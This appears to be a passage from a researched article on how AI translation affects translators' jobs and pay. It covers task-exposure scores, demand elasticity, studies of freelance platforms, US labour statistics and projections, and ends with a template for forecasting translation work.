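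Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, gives examples of where raw AI translation is adequate and where it needs checking. John Zimmerman, whose organisation has translated over 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI, thinks raw output is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. A medical translator found that AI had changed "micro" to "milli" in one text, which makes a dose a thousand times too high. In Zimmerman's own study of 119 articles, editors changed 27% of the AI's text, and 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. He concluded that the articles had to be checked before publication.

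The formula counts only losses that the client has to bear. If the patient suffers the harm and has no claim against the client, the formula understates what raw output costs society. Liability rules can therefore keep translators in work, and so can licensing. Most US states require certification for court interpreters, so better software can't replace them in those states until the rules change.

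### Exposure scores

Economists usually start from tasks instead of documents. Exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the best-known scores. Human annotators and GPT-4 went through the tasks in the O*NET database and put each into one of three groups:

- no exposure, if an LLM would save little time or lower the quality
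- direct exposure, if a chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half at the same quality
- exposure with extra software, if someone would first have to build a tool around the LLM

The strictest score counts only directly exposed tasks. An intermediate score also counts tasks that need extra software, at half weight, and the broadest counts them at full weight. Interpreters and translators had the highest strict score of any occupation in the human ratings, 76.5%, and the third-highest intermediate score, 82.4%. O*NET lists 17 tasks for them, so these percentages correspond to 13 directly exposed tasks and two that need extra software.

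Other methods rank interpreters and translators differently. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) scores jobs by the abilities they require rather than by their tasks. It ranks interpreters and translators 78th, just above speech-language pathologists and far below telemarketers, who come first.

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a successor that combines several of these measures, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It uses three theoretical scores, including that of Eloundou and colleagues, and two based on what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The bureau ranks 831 occupations on each source, takes the median rank for the theoretical and the observed sources, and sorts the occupations into four groups. The theoretical scores are already dated because they assume AI no better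 than that of mid-2023.

According to TechInformed, the top group contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives. The bureau expects that by 2035 employment will grow by nearly 4% for web developers and fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives. Occupations with the same exposure can therefore have opposite prospects in the bureau's forecast.

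### Why exposure doesn't predict job loss

A task that takes half as long with AI gets the same exposure score as one that disappears. The scores are also judgements about what is possible, not measurements. Translators topped an exposure ranking, but in the trials and agency records on translation, AI saved about 31% to 40% of the time on average, less than the 50% that counts as exposure.

Even an accurate figure for time saved doesn't determine employment, because lower prices bring in more work. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that post-edited translation cost about 40% less than conventional translation, and that customers responded by having more documents translated. If the time per word also falls by 40%, customers must order 67% more words to keep translators' total hours the same. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity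 of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise for each 1% fall in price:

| Elasticity | Words ordered | Translators' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +29% | −23% |
| 1 | +67% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +115% | +29% |

More translation doesn't help translators if machines do all of it. Colliander reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month. Translating that much would take about 20 million professionals, each working at 2,500 words a day. Nobody would have paid people to translate most of this text, so its volume is a poor guide to jobs lost or created.

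The number of different tasks in a job also matters. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the blog aleximas, explains this with the O-ring model, in which a worker's output is the product of the quality of each task. Suppose a worker divides eight hours evenly across four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Software then takes over two of the tasks at a quality of 0.5. The worker can spend twice as long on the other two and, if quality rises in proportion to time, reaches a quality of 2 on each. Output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2, or 1, the same as before. If the software is any better than this, the worker becomes more productive and may earn more.

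Doubling the time rarely doubles the quality, so the model overestimates the gain. But it explains why partial automation can help workers while automating the last task eliminates the job. Employers also have the strongest reason to pay for automating that last task, because they can't save the whole salary until then. Automating translation leaves few tasks in a freelance order, while an in-house translator who also manages terminology, briefs freelancers and advises colleagues has more left to do.

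### How machine translation has affected jobs so far

Economists have found measurable losses in translator employment dating from well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, whose results also appeared in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a mobile app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in places that used Google Translate more. To check that the software was the cause, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects use of the software but should have no other connection to translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

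Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023 than would otherwise have existed. The official count for 2023 was 78,300, so the profession would have been roughly a third larger. Most of the shortfall came from jobs that were never created rather than from dismissals. According to *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs*, the number of interpreters and translators rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018. A comparison between places also misses any loss that affects all of them equally, such as when a national client stops ordering translations from freelancers everywhere.

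*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found that orders for human translation on a large online marketplace fell after Google introduced its neural translation system in 2016 and 2017.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, studied freelancers on another platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They matched translators with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, but whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group's work changed from May–October 2022 to January–October 2023. Relative to the designers, translators took 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less. Web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more.

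The direction of the result for translators is more reliable than its size. When the comparison group was built in another way, jobs fell by about 5% and earnings by about 15%. Freelancers in the full translation sample accepted work in only about one month in five, so most monthly values are zero, which makes percentage changes calculated from logarithms hard to interpret.

Construction designers may also have been a poor comparison group. Photographers took 24% more jobs relative to designers after ChatGPT appeared, an increase the chatbot is unlikely to have caused. If construction design had a bad year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, the study overstates the gains in other occupations and understates the translators' losses.

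Other studies found smaller effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one in which freelancers in writing-related work had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline in exposed work began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This fits the evidence on Google Translate, and it means that analysts shouldn't attribute every loss after that date to LLMs.

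### The inflection point

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite results for translators and developers with a model in which AI has two effects. As AI does a larger share of the tasks, *a*, each job costs the freelancer less to complete, but more clients do without a freelancer. The volume of work per freelancer is proportional to:

S(a) − (1 − a) × c

S(a) is the size of the market, which shrinks faster and faster as AI improves, and *c* is the cost of a job without AI. Suppose *c* is 40 and S(a) is 100 − 50a². The expression is 60 without AI, peaks at 68 when AI does 40% of the tasks, and falls back to 60 when AI does 80%. The peak is the inflection point. Every improvement in AI before this point brings freelancers more work, and every improvement after it takes work away.

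On this view, ChatGPT had already passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development. The researchers tested the idea in 13 markets by estimating separate effects for the original ChatGPT and for GPT-4, released in March 2023. No market went from losing work to gaining it, which would have contradicted the model. But this was a weak test, because only three markets had lost work after the first release. Four others, including contract law and financial planning, went from gaining work to losing it, but two of those losses were too small to distinguish from zero and the other two barely passed a lenient test of statistical significance.

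The model still gives forecasters a reason not to extrapolate from good years. If post-editing has brought an agency more work so far, the next improvement in machine translation could bring still more or start to replace its editors.

### The latest figures on jobs and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* lists 73,900 jobs in the United States in 2025. Earlier editions listed 75,300 for 2024 and 78,300 for 2023. This is a 5.6% drop in two years, although revisions between editions may account for part of it.

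The fall seems to have come entirely from the self-employed. Slator gives their share for 2023 as 32%, or about 25,100 people, and by 2025 it was 28%, or about 20,700. The number of employees was about 53,200 in both years. This agrees with the evidence from online platforms that freelancers lose work first. The official count combines translators with interpreters, who work with speech in places such as hospitals and courts, so employment in written translation may have fallen more steeply than the count shows.

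Pay in the occupation is still above the national median, but the gap is narrowing. The median employee earned $60,170 in May 2025, 18% more than the median for all workers. In 2016, the difference was 25%, according to figures in Slator. FT中文网 reports that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true if FT中文网 is comparing them with the mean, which very high salaries pull upwards. The same article reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

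The quality of the work has changed too. Experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse to post-edit, and less skilled people are taking their place. Qiao and colleagues also found that experienced translators were more likely to leave the platform. In a Swedish union survey that Colliander cites, 36% of translators said AI had made assignments harder to get, and 46% reported pressure on pay.

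Chinese figures look more mixed. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports a talk in which the head of a Beijing translation school cited a 2026 industry report. The report found that the industry's output fell in 2025, when machines alone delivered nearly 30% of companies' translation tasks and post-editing accounted for about 40%. Yet the number of people working in translation grew by 0.9% to about 6.87 million. More people were therefore sharing less revenue, unless output fell only because the figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. Some of the missing revenue has probably gone to those companies.

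### Customer service

The evidence on customer service is also mixed. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, freelancers in community management, which the platform counts as customer service, took on about 10% more jobs after ChatGPT's release, though the comparison with construction designers may exaggerate this gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projects a 5% fall in customer service jobs because it expects advances in AI and speech processing to let computers handle more of the interactions.

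The bureau expects larger falls in other office jobs that involve calls and text, but not only because of AI. According to TechInformed, the bureau projects that telephone operator jobs will fall by nearly 28% by 2035, and word processor and typist jobs by 34%. It attributes the fall in operator jobs to automated phone systems and the fall in typing jobs partly to other workers taking over the typing. Attributing all of these losses to language models would overstate the models' effect.

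### Official projections

The US government has projected employment for interpreters and translators for many years, so forecasters can check its record. The older figures below come from Montclair State University's *Translation and Interpreting*, NYU (2017) and Slator, and the one for 2034 from O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*:

| Target year | Projected growth | Projected jobs | Nearest actual figure |
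|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46% | 92,900 | 78,300 (2023) |
| 2024 | 29% | 78,500 | 75,300 (2024) |
| 2026 | 18% | 80,300 | 73,900 (2025) |
| 2034 | 2% | 76,600 | 73,900 (2025) |
| 2035 | 2% | 75,400 | none yet |

The projection for 2022 was far too high. The one for 2024 was only 4% too high, a good result for a ten-year forecast, but by then employment was already falling. The occupation would have to gain 6,400 jobs in a year to meet the projection for 2026. The latest two projections both show slight growth over a decade, although the later one starts from a figure 1,400 lower.

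This pattern follows from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' method. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau says it adjusts for new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a change, noting that technology has usually changed occupations gradually.

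The bureau's caution now looks excessive for translators. It says computers can't yet match human translators in most cases, but in recent tests the best systems match professionals on average for some kinds of written text. Its expectation of growth among interpreters is better supported, because it expects more demand for sign language interpreting through video relay services, and machines do worse on speech. The 2% figure is best treated as a projection of what would happen if AI progress slowed to the historical pace of technology.

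### A template for forecasts

A forecaster can replace that assumption with explicit estimates for one kind of text and one group of clients:

1. **Quality threshold.** Work out the error rate at which raw output becomes the cheapest option, and estimate when machines will reach it. For the $50,000 contract, the threshold is 0.28% if edited text always has 0.2% errors and 0.09% if editors remove 90% of them. If the raw rate starts at 2% and halves every 18 months, machines reach the first threshold in about four years and the second in nearly seven.
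2. **Adoption lag.** Estimate how long clients take to switch once it pays. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, translators' jobs were down 7% by January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and about 12% by that autumn. Hospitals, courts and large companies will take longer because of contracts, regulations and liability.
3. **Demand response.** Estimate how much more text clients will order at lower prices, and count only the part that still needs a person.
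4. **Range.** Repeat the calculation with low and high values for each estimate.

Suppose an agency now pays for 10,000 hours of translators' work a year and wants a forecast for 2031. The hours left are today's hours multiplied by the share of work that people still do, the time each word takes compared with today, and the volume of text compared with today. These figures are invented:

| | Slow change | Middle case | Fast change |
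|---|---|---|---|
| Work for which raw output is cheapest | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Share of that work whose clients have switched | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Work that people still do | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| Time per word | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Volume of text | 130% | 120% | 110% |
| Hours in 2031 | 10,530 | 6,720 | 2,850 |

The range runs from a 5% rise to a 72% fall, and the estimate that affects it most is the share of work that people still do. Varying only that share, with the middle values for the rest, gives 3,550 to 8,640 hours. Varying only the time per word gives 5,880 to 7,560, and varying only the volume gives 6,160 to 7,280. The agency would therefore learn more from asking clients when they would accept unedited output than from another study of editing speed.

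A fall in hours of work doesn't necessarily cause an equal fall in jobs. An agency with 33% less work might dismiss a third of its staff, stop using freelancers or give everyone fewer hours. The forecaster should specify the outcome, the date and the data that will be used to judge the forecast, such as the official count of self-employed interpreters and translators for 2030, and give a probability for each part of the range. The forecaster should also record the current error rate, the share of work delivered as unedited machine output and the volume of orders, and check them every year. If unedited output already accounts for 30% of the work in 2028, the middle case for 2031 underestimated the pace of automation.
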